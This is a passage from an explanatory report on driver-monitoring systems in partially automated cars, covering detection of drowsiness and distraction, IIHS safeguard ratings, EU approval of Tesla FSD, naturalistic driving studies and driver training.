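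A manufacturer can prevent drivers from switching off monitoring during partial automation. A driver who finds it annoying must then put up with it, drive by hand or find a way to fool it. Driving by hand is a safe outcome, but a company selling automation doesn't want to encourage it.

One way to reduce annoyance is to vary the glance limit with the danger. Subaru's distraction warnings may come sooner if the car detects an obstacle ahead, and a car could in principle allow longer glances on an empty road. But this does not help if the system fails silently.

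### Detecting drowsiness

To detect drowsiness, software measures how far the eyelids have dropped and for how long. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are at least 80% closed:

PERCLOS = 100 × (time with eyes at least 80% closed) ÷ (total time observed).

One measure of drowsiness is the percentage of time that a driver's eyes are mostly closed, so nine seconds in a minute scores 15%. Ordinary blinks are so brief that they add little. The measure needs a period of observation, but a driver who nods off for just two seconds at 70 mph travels 63 metres, so systems also check for single long closures. Looking down at a phone lowers the eyelids too, so distraction can register as drowsiness.

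Subaru's system uses how long each eye closure lasts and the percentage of time the eyes are closed. It first beeps once, with a suggestion to take a break, then beeps five times, and finally beeps continuously until it detects that the driver's eyes are open.

False alarms are a bigger problem for drowsiness warnings than for distraction warnings because drowsiness is rarer. Cox and colleagues cite a large study of everyday driving in which drivers were visibly drowsy in less than 2% of ordinary segments and visibly distracted in almost 52%. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of cases and raise a false alarm in 5% of the segments where nothing is wrong. If drivers were distracted 52% of the time and drowsy 2% of the time, about 95% of its distraction warnings would be correct, but only 27% of its drowsiness warnings.

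The owners' answers fit this pattern. Of the 1,163 who had received a drowsiness warning, 81% said they had received one when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep. People are poor judges of their own sleepiness, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct. A correct warning could also justify several false ones, because visible drowsiness raises the risk of a crash more than some distracting activities do.

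The NTSB reports that Ford designed the camera in the 2022 Mach-E to detect only distraction, and that a separate feature looks for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering. That feature cannot work while BlueCruise is steering. A driver whose eyes stay closed may still set off the distraction timer, but the system then has no measure designed to detect a driver gradually falling asleep.

Tesla's monitoring has raised similar doubts. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether the monitoring works. The videos of sleeping drivers show that some can fall asleep without the car immediately stopping or waking them. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers the system woke before anyone could film them.

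### A wandering mind

Cognitive disengagement is harder to detect than sleep because it has no obvious outward sign. A driver planning dinner and a driver studying the traffic may both sit upright with open eyes, looking straight ahead. Researchers look for subtler signs, such as a gaze that moves less or pupils that change size. But a straight, empty road can also make the gaze move less, and pupils respond strongly to light.

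Steering is one of the better clues that a driver's mind is wandering in ordinary driving, because people steer differently when they daydream. Partial automation removes that clue because the car does the steering. It is also difficult to build a detector without knowing when drivers in the training data were daydreaming. Researchers can interrupt drivers and ask, but the question brings their attention back.

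### Combining several sensors

Each sensor misses different things, so manufacturers and researchers combine them. Many cars already have cameras and steering-wheel sensors, so pairing those is more practical than measuring brain waves or heart rate.

The gain from using more than one sensor depends on how the software combines their signals. Suppose that each of two sensors misses 20% of inattentive moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of attentive ones, and that their errors are independent. If the car warns when either sensor indicates a problem, it misses 4% of inattentive moments, but false alarms rise to almost 10%. If it warns only when both do, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but it misses 36% of inattentive moments.

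Different sensors' errors are seldom independent. A driver who daydreams with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road passes both the hand and gaze checks, and a third sensor of the same kind would not help. The best combinations use sensors that fail for different reasons. For example, hand tracking could detect the phone that Ford's gaze tracking missed.

Driver monitoring can also miss alcohol impairment. The NTSB found that the driver in Philadelphia was impaired and probably distracted, and Ford had not designed its camera to detect impairment. The board repeated its recommendation that NHTSA require all new vehicles to have alcohol detection, advanced driver monitoring that can prevent or limit impaired driving, or both. NHTSA has missed Congress's deadline for requiring such technology.

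### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS testers try both to trigger the monitoring system and to fool it. They cover the camera with black foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, and strap a weight of up to five pounds to the steering wheel. In other tests, the driver looks down at the center of the wheel, first moving only the eyes and then the whole head, or holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. The system has 15 seconds to react to the downward look or the block.

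A longer test checks what happens if the driver keeps looking down and ignores every warning. For a good mark, the car must use two kinds of alert within 10 seconds and either add a third or start slowing down within 20. To earn full credit for its emergency procedures, it must start slowing within 35 seconds (more than a kilometre of travel at 70 mph), call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

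Testers run nearly every test three times and count the worst result. They drive on straight, flat roads in daylight and good weather, and the driver may not wear sunglasses in tests that involve eye tracking. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about performance at night, when both of the Ford crashes happened. The program also does not test for drowsiness or mind wandering.

*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the IIHS's ratings for 14 systems from nine manufacturers. None was rated good. Teammate in the Lexus LS was acceptable, one system in the GMC Sierra and one in the Nissan Ariya were marginal, and the other 11 were poor.

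The systems differed widely in how quickly they responded. Teammate gave a sound and a message after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Nissan's hands-on system responded after about six seconds but did not add a third kind of alert, a pulse of the brakes, until about 21 seconds, just missing the 20-second mark. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes had no driver-monitoring camera. Only General Motors' system had all three emergency procedures.

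A poor overall rating did not always mean poor monitoring. Ford's two systems came close to meeting every monitoring requirement and met all those for attention reminders, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy. They still received poor ratings because the IIHS adds up demerits in seven categories, some of which have little to do with watching the driver. A system that does badly on safety features, for instance by working with the seat belt unfastened or automatic braking switched off, gets 50 demerits, enough on its own for a poor rating.

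The scoring can also be lenient about monitoring. A system that tracks the driver's eyes and head but not the hands gets five demerits, and any total below ten earns the top rating, "good". So a car could be rated good without detecting a phone in its driver's hands.

These results are from March 2024, and manufacturers can change much of what the tests measured with a software update. The IIHS expected rapid improvement, and the Tesla software it tested predated a December 2023 recall. According to the NTSB, Consumer Reports' assessments of partial automation differ from the IIHS's for some of the same vehicles.

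### Rules in Europe

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. According to the NTSB, the warning system must monitor the driver's gaze and work whether the driver is steering by hand or using partial automation. Euro NCAP sets stricter limits, but they are voluntary.

Partial automation must also meet UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help to control the car under a driver's supervision. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla's FSD does not fully comply because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a country provisionally approve new technology that falls outside the existing rules. The European Commission then examines whether the technology is equally safe. Ford had already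 won approval for BlueCruise by the same route, according to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

RDW gave Tesla provisional approval for FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing program covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on European roads and over 4,500 scenarios on test tracks. In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW calls the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In April, the agency had called it safer than other such systems, according to a statement quoted by Juurikas (2026) in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands*.

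RDW compared Tesla's system with other driver assistance systems. It did not claim that a supervised Tesla is as safe as an attentive person driving by hand, which is a harder standard to meet. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed, so outsiders can't easily check how well the monitoring performed. American experience with FSD is not a reliable substitute, because RDW says the US and European versions are not comparable.

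The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected within a week. In its letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the group raised concerns about systems that allow hands-off driving and start maneuvers by themselves. It added that FSD appeared to go beyond even the planned changes to Regulation 171, which the group already considered risky.

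Several governments had doubts too, and France was among the most outspoken on speed and driver monitoring. Tesla responded by tightening the monitoring. Jakobi reports that attention warnings now come earlier and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Drivers can also set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Neither Tesla's claims nor the regulators' statements include a miss rate for the old or new monitoring, so it isn't possible to say how much the changes help.

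A committee of EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. France said on 4 December that it would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Twelve countries had recognized the Dutch approval by the start of December, but Germany had not. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

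### Rules in China and the United States

Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China on 4 December, after regulatory delays there too. Claims Journal reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected full approval in China and the EU before the end of the month.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, so manufacturers choose their own time limits. In 2020, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA and SAE develop a standard together and that NHTSA then make it compulsory. SAE never replied to the NTSB and, according to NHTSA, showed little interest in taking part. NHTSA continued the research alone and presented some initial results in November 2025, but it has not proposed a rule.

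In its 2026 report, the NTSB replaced that request with a more specific one. It wants NHTSA to require that monitoring systems in new partially automated cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes, but only in new vehicles. Neither NHTSA nor Ford has to follow the board's recommendations.

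## Observation of drivers in everyday use

Track and simulator experiments are short, and the drivers know that researchers are testing them. To see how people supervise a car in everyday driving, researchers fit cameras to cars and let volunteers drive wherever they like for weeks or months. Most of these studies find that drivers pay less attention when automation is on, but one of the largest found no case in which a driver took over too late.

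### What an instrumented car records

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which describes a long-running project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines naturalistic driving as driving without the constraints of a strict experimental design. The researchers collect video, sound and vehicle data over days, months or years. Some volunteers borrow a car for a month, and others let the researchers put cameras in their own cars.

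In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) used Teslas from this project. Cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's seat, the center display and the road ahead, while another device recorded the car's internal data, including whether the automation was on. Trained annotators went through the clips frame by frame, at 30 frames per second of video, and labelled where the driver was looking, which hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing. A second annotator rechecked 30% of the clips.

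Researchers cannot tell from video where drivers are looking when it is dark or the drivers wear dark glasses, and Mueller and colleagues could not code the driver's gaze in about a third of their clips. Video also reveals little about what drivers are thinking. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues therefore combined it with other measurements in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. In the procedure described in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, 30 people first took test drives while researchers recorded their brain activity and reactions to a signal, then commuted in the cars for six to eight weeks on camera.

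Studies of this size can show what drivers do with their eyes and hands, but crashes are too rare for them to show whether drivers crash more with automation. The 14 drivers in the Tesla study covered 12,161 miles with the automation on. At the hypothetical rate used earlier for an attentive driver, one crash every 500,000 miles, there was about a 2% chance that any of them would crash. If automation had made crashes ten times as frequent, the chance would still have been only about 22%.

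### A month in a Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering but requires the driver to hold the wheel. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

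Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analyzed these ten drivers again along with 19 others. Volvo had updated the software twice in the meantime, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time on highways and similar roads that drivers spent on activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the center screen.

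| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software (10) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| One update (10) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Two updates (9) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers with the original software or one update were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but after two weeks the reverse was true. Drivers with both updates spent about a third of their time on other activities from the beginning. Growing trust could explain the change in the first group, but the second group's behavior suggests that some people relax almost at once.

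The rise from 7.4% to 24.7% is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people with one update used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total. They were busy with something else for about nine of those minutes, nearly all of it eating, grooming or similar tasks, so one long meal could account for much of that time.

The drivers with both updates used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so their figures are more reliable, but the software may not have caused them. The researchers had also begun recruiting people based on how many highway miles they drove, and had changed the training to emphasize the automation's benefits.

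Hands-free driving also increased, though reports of the size of the increase have been confusing. IIHS, which ran the trial with MIT, found errors in the original video coding and had all the Volvo footage recoded. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), it wrote that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the start. *Rinse and repeat* gives an odds ratio of 9.55 for the change over time, and 17.4 for Pilot Assist compared with driving by hand in the last two weeks. Both ratios start from a low base. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two.

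Drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they did so on quiet stretches, where they might have turned to other activities anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates the effect of automation. But they also chose when to use cruise control, and in the last two weeks two of the three groups did no more of these activities with cruise control than when driving by hand. Automatic steering is therefore a more likely cause of the increase than the choice of road.

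Measurements of mental workload gave a contrary result. Reagan and colleagues describe experiments in which McDonnell and others tested people before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. After the six weeks, people had a higher workload with the automation on than when driving by hand. Perhaps drivers work harder at supervision on a test drive than they do alone on a familiar road.

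It is also unclear how dangerous the extra activities are. Someone who eats while the car steers and keeps its distance should be safer than someone who eats while driving by hand, other things being equal. The extra risk comes when the car makes a mistake, and observing 29 drivers for a month is unlikely to capture that.

### Adapting to Tesla's attention reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers respond to a monitoring system once they are used to it. None of their 14 volunteers had used partial automation before. Each received about 90 minutes of instruction and then drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot used a torque sensor in the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands. When the sensor detected no hands, the center display silently showed a small icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car added beeps, and finally slowed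 down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers set off 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the silent first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
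| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The drop in escalations is encouraging for monitoring, because drivers learned to respond before the warnings became serious, and long spells of ignoring them became rarer. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating reminders change behavior both in the moment and over time.

But the drivers also learned how much the system would let them do. In the clips around first-stage reminders, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner. The researchers describe a shift from long lapses to shorter, more frequent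 ones.

Drivers spent about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles with a reminder showing in week 1 and 1,040 seconds in week 4, a rough estimate made by multiplying the frequency of reminders by their average length. The total rose slightly because drivers set off more reminders, even though they ended each one sooner.

Drivers came to respond faster to the reminder, but when they had both hands off the wheel, they took just as long to put one back in the fourth week as in the first. In 14% of cases, drivers instead ended the reminder by turning a dial on the steering wheel, and in 3% by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Part of what they learned may have been which movement stopped the reminder.

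The reminders did little to make drivers look at the road more. Drivers were looking at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder. This fell to 56% while the reminder was showing, because they looked at the display, and returned to 74% afterwards. In about half of cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These drivers may have been watching the road well until the reminder appeared.

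The annotators coded only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the study does not establish that drivers became less attentive over whole trips. The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because one person accounted for 12 of the 16, though this does show how persistent an individual can be. Short lapses are probably less dangerous than long ones, but IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that they could become so frequent that the attentive periods between them have little value.

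### "Functional vigilance" among Autopilot drivers

Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They used the same MIT project's recordings of Tesla drivers, who covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. They defined "functional vigilance" as the ability both to detect critical signals and to judge when to drive by hand and when to let the car drive.

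The researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found about 8,700 "tricky situations", challenging circumstances that could in theory have led to a crash. Several annotators then discussed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and none involved a slow or missed response.

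A commenter on Slashdot who said he had taken part gave an example of such anticipation. He had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, and this was the reason for many of the times he switched it off. In this case, the selective trust Koopman describes helped the driver.

The study's main weakness is that it drew its cases from Autopilot disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* reports that the car initiated only 0.5% of these. In nearly all the rest, the driver had already taken over. The sample therefore leaves out drivers who failed to notice an error, left Autopilot on and happened not to crash.

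To calculate a miss rate, researchers would need to count the dangerous situations in which drivers did nothing as well as those in which they acted. Fridman and colleagues mostly counted situations in which drivers acted, so their data cannot be used to estimate how often a driver should have taken over and did not. They did check for late takeovers, and finding none among 8,700 is impressive. If the annotators judged correctly and the cases were independent, the true rate of late takeovers was probably below one in 2,900.

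The drivers also had plenty of practice. They met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, and fewer than a quarter of the cars had anything newer than Tesla's first-generation hardware. Fridman and colleagues suggested that drivers had learned the system's limits by using it, and that it had trouble often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. If so, the result supports the automation conundrum, because better software would remove both the practice and the reason for distrust. Volvo's test drivers, whose car had performed almost perfectly until the final emergency, did much worse.

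In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer criticized the choice of drivers. The researchers recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, so the sample may have included company enthusiasts eager to show that Autopilot was safe. People who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass criminal and driving record checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer acknowledged that a dispute with Fridman had affected his view of the work, but the facts about recruitment, screening and training don't depend on that view.

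Nobody crashed during the study, but roughly 112,500 miles on Autopilot is too few to say much about safety. Zero crashes over that distance is statistically compatible with a crash rate as high as one every 37,500 miles. Niedermeyer quotes Musk, who promoted the study's findings, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent.

The MIT finding is compatible with the Volvo and Tesla trials. A driver can eat lunch on an empty highway and still switch the automation off before a hill where it always performs poorly. Such a driver is functionally vigilant toward problems they know, but may be unprepared for a new one.

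### Where drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, by another MIT team, used 290 occasions on which drivers took over from Autopilot, according to Input. Electrek reports that drivers paid noticeably less attention to the road when Autopilot was on. Their glances away from the road were longer on average, and they looked at the mirrors and side windows less often than when they drove by hand.

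These cars monitored steering torque, so drivers could avoid warnings by nudging the wheel and had no reason to shorten their glances away from the road. With a camera that tracks gaze, the easiest way to avoid a warning is to look at the road. The Tesla drivers in Mueller's study looked at the road no more after a steering reminder than before it, whereas Volvo's test drivers looked at the road more when they got gaze reminders, though fuller instructions may have contributed.

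Volvo's drivers had only half an hour to get used to the reminders. Over a month, drivers might learn the timing of gaze reminders, just as Tesla drivers learned the timing of steering reminders. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people needed only fairly brief exposure to develop a sense of when reminders would start. A very short look ahead could reset Ford's timer, so a driver with a timer like that might learn to glance up without taking anything in. Even so, a habit of looking up occasionally prepares drivers for an emergency better than a habit of nudging the wheel.

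A fair comparison of hands-free cars with cameras and hands-on cars with torque sensors would need similar drivers on similar roads. Super Cruise and BlueCruise allow hands-free driving only on approved highways, while owners can use some hands-on systems almost anywhere. If hands-free drivers looked away more, it could be because their roads were easier, and the cameras might still be preventing longer glances away from the road.

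The car's displays also affect where drivers look. When the automation switches itself off in real driving, drivers take shorter glances at the road and look back and forth between the road and the instrument panel, probably to find out what has happened. A driver-monitoring camera may register this as poor attention, but a clearer display would help more than another warning.

### What owners say they do

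Surveys can reach many more people than instrumented cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed regular users for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* and found that some were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. They report that with automation on, drivers more often did things they were not supposed to do, did them for longer, and believed that doing them was safer than when driving by hand. The amount of potential misuse differed significantly between manufacturers' systems.

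This belief is partly reasonable, since the car will usually stay in its lane while the driver looks at a phone. General warnings about distraction may therefore have little effect on owners, who may accept that texting is dangerous and still think the automation makes it safe enough.

Regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant. That gives them a reason to put up with frequent first-stage reminders and avoid the later stages, as the Tesla volunteers did. Many owners misunderstood lockouts, including some whose own cars had them. In the Tesla trial, three of the four people who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them each did so once within two seconds.

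Surveys are a limited measure of attention. People forget brief glances, may not want to admit to breaking the rules, and cannot report hazards they failed to notice. Surveys are more useful for learning what drivers think their car can do and which features they would tolerate.

### Sharing the steering

Some systems let the driver adjust the car's position within the lane without switching the automation off, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation to see whether cooperative steering affects how willing they are to step in (IIHS, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, 2024).

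Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow shared steering, whereas GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, in the versions studied, stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make. One showed a clear road, another a truck towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line, and a third the same truck weaving in and out of its lane. They then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

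| Video | Owners with shared steering more likely to steer aside by | Less likely to keep their hands off the wheel by |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% | Similar in both groups |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% | 40% |
| Weaving trailer | 29% | 48% |

These are relative differences. For example, if 30% of the other owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the weaving trailer, about 16% of those with shared steering would have done so.

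Mueller suggests that people hesitate to steer when doing so switches the automation off, because repeatedly turning it back on is a nuisance. Drivers in the Leeds simulator had a similar reason not to brake. Owners' beliefs about their cars do not seem to explain the difference, because most owners thought their system allowed shared steering whether or not it did.

Hands-free driving does not obviously explain the difference either, because each group included owners of one hands-free and one hands-on system. But with only two brands in each group, other differences between the cars or their buyers could be responsible. The owners were also saying what they would do after a video had drawn their attention to a threat, whereas on the road they would first have to notice the trailer.

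In the Volvo trial, two updates to Pilot Assist let drivers steer more before the automation gave up control, yet the drivers with both updates were the most distracted. That group differed from the others in several ways, so the comparison does not show that shared steering failed, but it suggests that shared steering might keep drivers' hands involved without keeping their eyes on the road. Keeping their hands involved would still be useful when the car swerves or another vehicle drifts toward it, because the driver needs to steer at once.

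### Drivers asleep in moving Teslas

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Popa reports that NBC also found 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* that police in Ottawa charged a Model Y driver in November for sleeping at the wheel, after other cases in Canada earlier in the year.

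Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about the videos. He asked whether they pointed to a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring, and what Tesla had told regulators about how often drivers behaved this way. His office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), gives 30 September as the deadline for an answer. Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

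In the letter, Krishnamoorthi also objected to messages that Tesla had reportedly begun to show drivers, such as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He argued that this message might encourage people to use a system that needs constant supervision just when they are least able to supervise it. FSD may still keep the car in its lane better than a sleepy driver would, but it also gives the driver less to do, so they may fall asleep sooner.

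Some owners evade the monitoring by blocking or fooling the camera. Tests under normal conditions therefore overestimate how well the equipment works on the people most determined to misuse the automation. Improving the camera's view of cooperative drivers does little to stop this unless the car also prevents automated driving when the camera has no clear view of the driver.

Nobody can work out from the videos how often drivers fall asleep. An episode enters the collection only if someone sees the sleeping driver, films the car and posts the video, and a journalist then finds it. The 43 videos would represent 4,300 episodes if one in 100 were collected, but 4.3 million if only one in 100,000 were. Even a complete count of episodes would not give a rate, because the number of hours people drove with the automation on is also missing.

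The number of videos from 2026 does not show that sleeping at the wheel has become more common. The number could also rise because more cars have the software, more people film them or journalists take more interest. The videos do not always show which system was on, or whether any was. Carscoops could not tell whether a Model X in one video it described was using FSD or Autopilot.

Instrumented cars avoid these problems but record too few hours to capture rare behavior reliably. The Tesla volunteers' 12,161 miles amount to about 200 hours at 60 mph. If drivers fell asleep once every 1,000 hours, a study of that length would have about an 80% chance of recording no cases. Tesla's own cabin cameras cover far more driving and could provide a better estimate, but it would leave out drivers who had fooled the cameras.

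## Studies of training and of selecting drivers

Most of the drivers in these studies had little training in supervising automation, and researchers seldom chose them for being good at it. Trained or carefully selected drivers might do better. Experiments show that training can make people check a machine more and look away from the road for shorter periods. There is much less evidence that trained drivers catch more failures, or that the benefit lasts. Psychologists can partly predict who will do well on laboratory watch-keeping tasks, but nobody seems to have shown that a test predicts how well people supervise a real car.

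### Practice with automation that fails

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. Practice in which the machine fails has given better results.

Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin tested this in two experiments in 2008, each with 24 people. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that ran by itself. When a fault occurred, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, which they could check against further information before acting. In the first experiment, people who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

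In the second experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some participants to a different kind of failure, faults that the aid did not report, and told the others only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed faults relied less on the alarm afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

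People who learn to distrust a machine in one respect may therefore go on trusting it in others, much as Koopman describes for drivers. A course would have to cover each important kind of failure, and Tesla itself says nobody can list them all. But the second experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on how people treated the diagnoses.

Private drivers rarely get this kind of practice. Staging a silent failure on a public road would be dangerous, so drivers would need a simulator or a test track, and most learn about their cars in much cheaper ways.

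### What drivers know and what they do

Many drivers do not know the limitations of their driver assistance systems. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, cites a survey in which 72% of drivers were unaware of the limitations of their own adaptive cruise control. In another, only 17% correctly answered a question testing their understanding of such systems. Drivers mostly learn about the systems by trial and error or from the manual. In DeGuzman's own survey, owners understood the limitations no better than people without the technology, and both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them.

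Some experiments suggest that knowing about the system helps drivers take over sooner. In one simulator study that DeGuzman reviews, drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, drivers who had trained with material from an owner's manual took over fastest, ahead of those with six months' experience of the system, and those with neither were slowest.

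Those drivers experienced the failure in a simulator, where several events required them to take over. The drivers in Volvo's study had learned in a lesson that their car did not detect objects, yet after half an hour in which the car made no mistakes, more than a quarter of them still hit an object.

Researchers have also compared ways of teaching the same limitations. The experiments DeGuzman reviews found few differences between them, and the results for knowledge did not always match those for behavior.

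| Training compared | Effect on knowledge | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, or videos on the car's own screen | No significant difference | No significant difference in time spent looking away |
| Manual, video, or demonstration on the road | No clear advantage for any method | After the demonstration, drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their foot away from the pedals for longer |
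| Manual alone, or with video and simulator practice | People with the fuller training overestimated their own knowledge less | They said they would be more inclined to take over, but researchers did not test it |

People rated the road demonstration more useful than the other methods, although it was followed by more hands-off driving. Perhaps seeing the car work most of the time also encouraged people to rely on it.

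The way trainers name and describe a system also affects how drivers use it. In the same experiment, some participants were given an optimistic description of a car with "AutonoDrive", and others a more realistic description of one with "DriveAssist". Participants in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to think that the car could handle situations beyond its abilities, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. In a separate study, drivers who had learned about the sensors and their ranges were no better at judging when to take over than drivers who had not.

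Training also has to reach drivers. Casner and Hutchins, drawing on pilot training, proposed 26 things that drivers should learn about the automation, themselves and the driving task. Pilots must train for their job, but no rule requires American car buyers to train. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* therefore treated getting drivers to use training material as a separate problem. Its researchers considered formats such as a flip-book and a video on the car's center screen, then ran an on-road experiment to see how much drivers used the material they were offered.

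### Training drivers whose gaze the car monitors

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) tested whether training adds any benefit when the car already warns drivers who look away, and which message works best. One training video taught a series of situations in which the car might fail. The other gave only two examples and emphasized that the driver is responsible for the car and must always watch the road.

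Of the 40 participants, 13 watched the video about limitations, 13 watched the one about responsibility, and 14 watched neither. Each video lasted about eight minutes. All 40 drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, automatic lane keeping and an eye tracker. If a driver looked away for three seconds, a red eye appeared above the dashboard, and after four seconds the car began to beep. A tablet beside the wheel offered a distracting task similar to searching for a song, and the researchers told drivers they could earn a bonus for doing it well and driving well.

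Each driver faced eight events in which another vehicle braked or changed lanes ahead. The car could slow down enough by itself in half of them, and the driver had to act in the rest. Most events followed visible clues, such as a car in the next lane closing in on a slow truck before pulling out.

The responsibility video had its clearest effect on long glances at the tablet, those lasting three seconds or more. Before there was any sign of an event, drivers who had watched the video made these glances 75% less often than untrained drivers and 65% less often than those who had learned about limitations. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the data are compatible with a reduction of 35% to 90% compared with no training.

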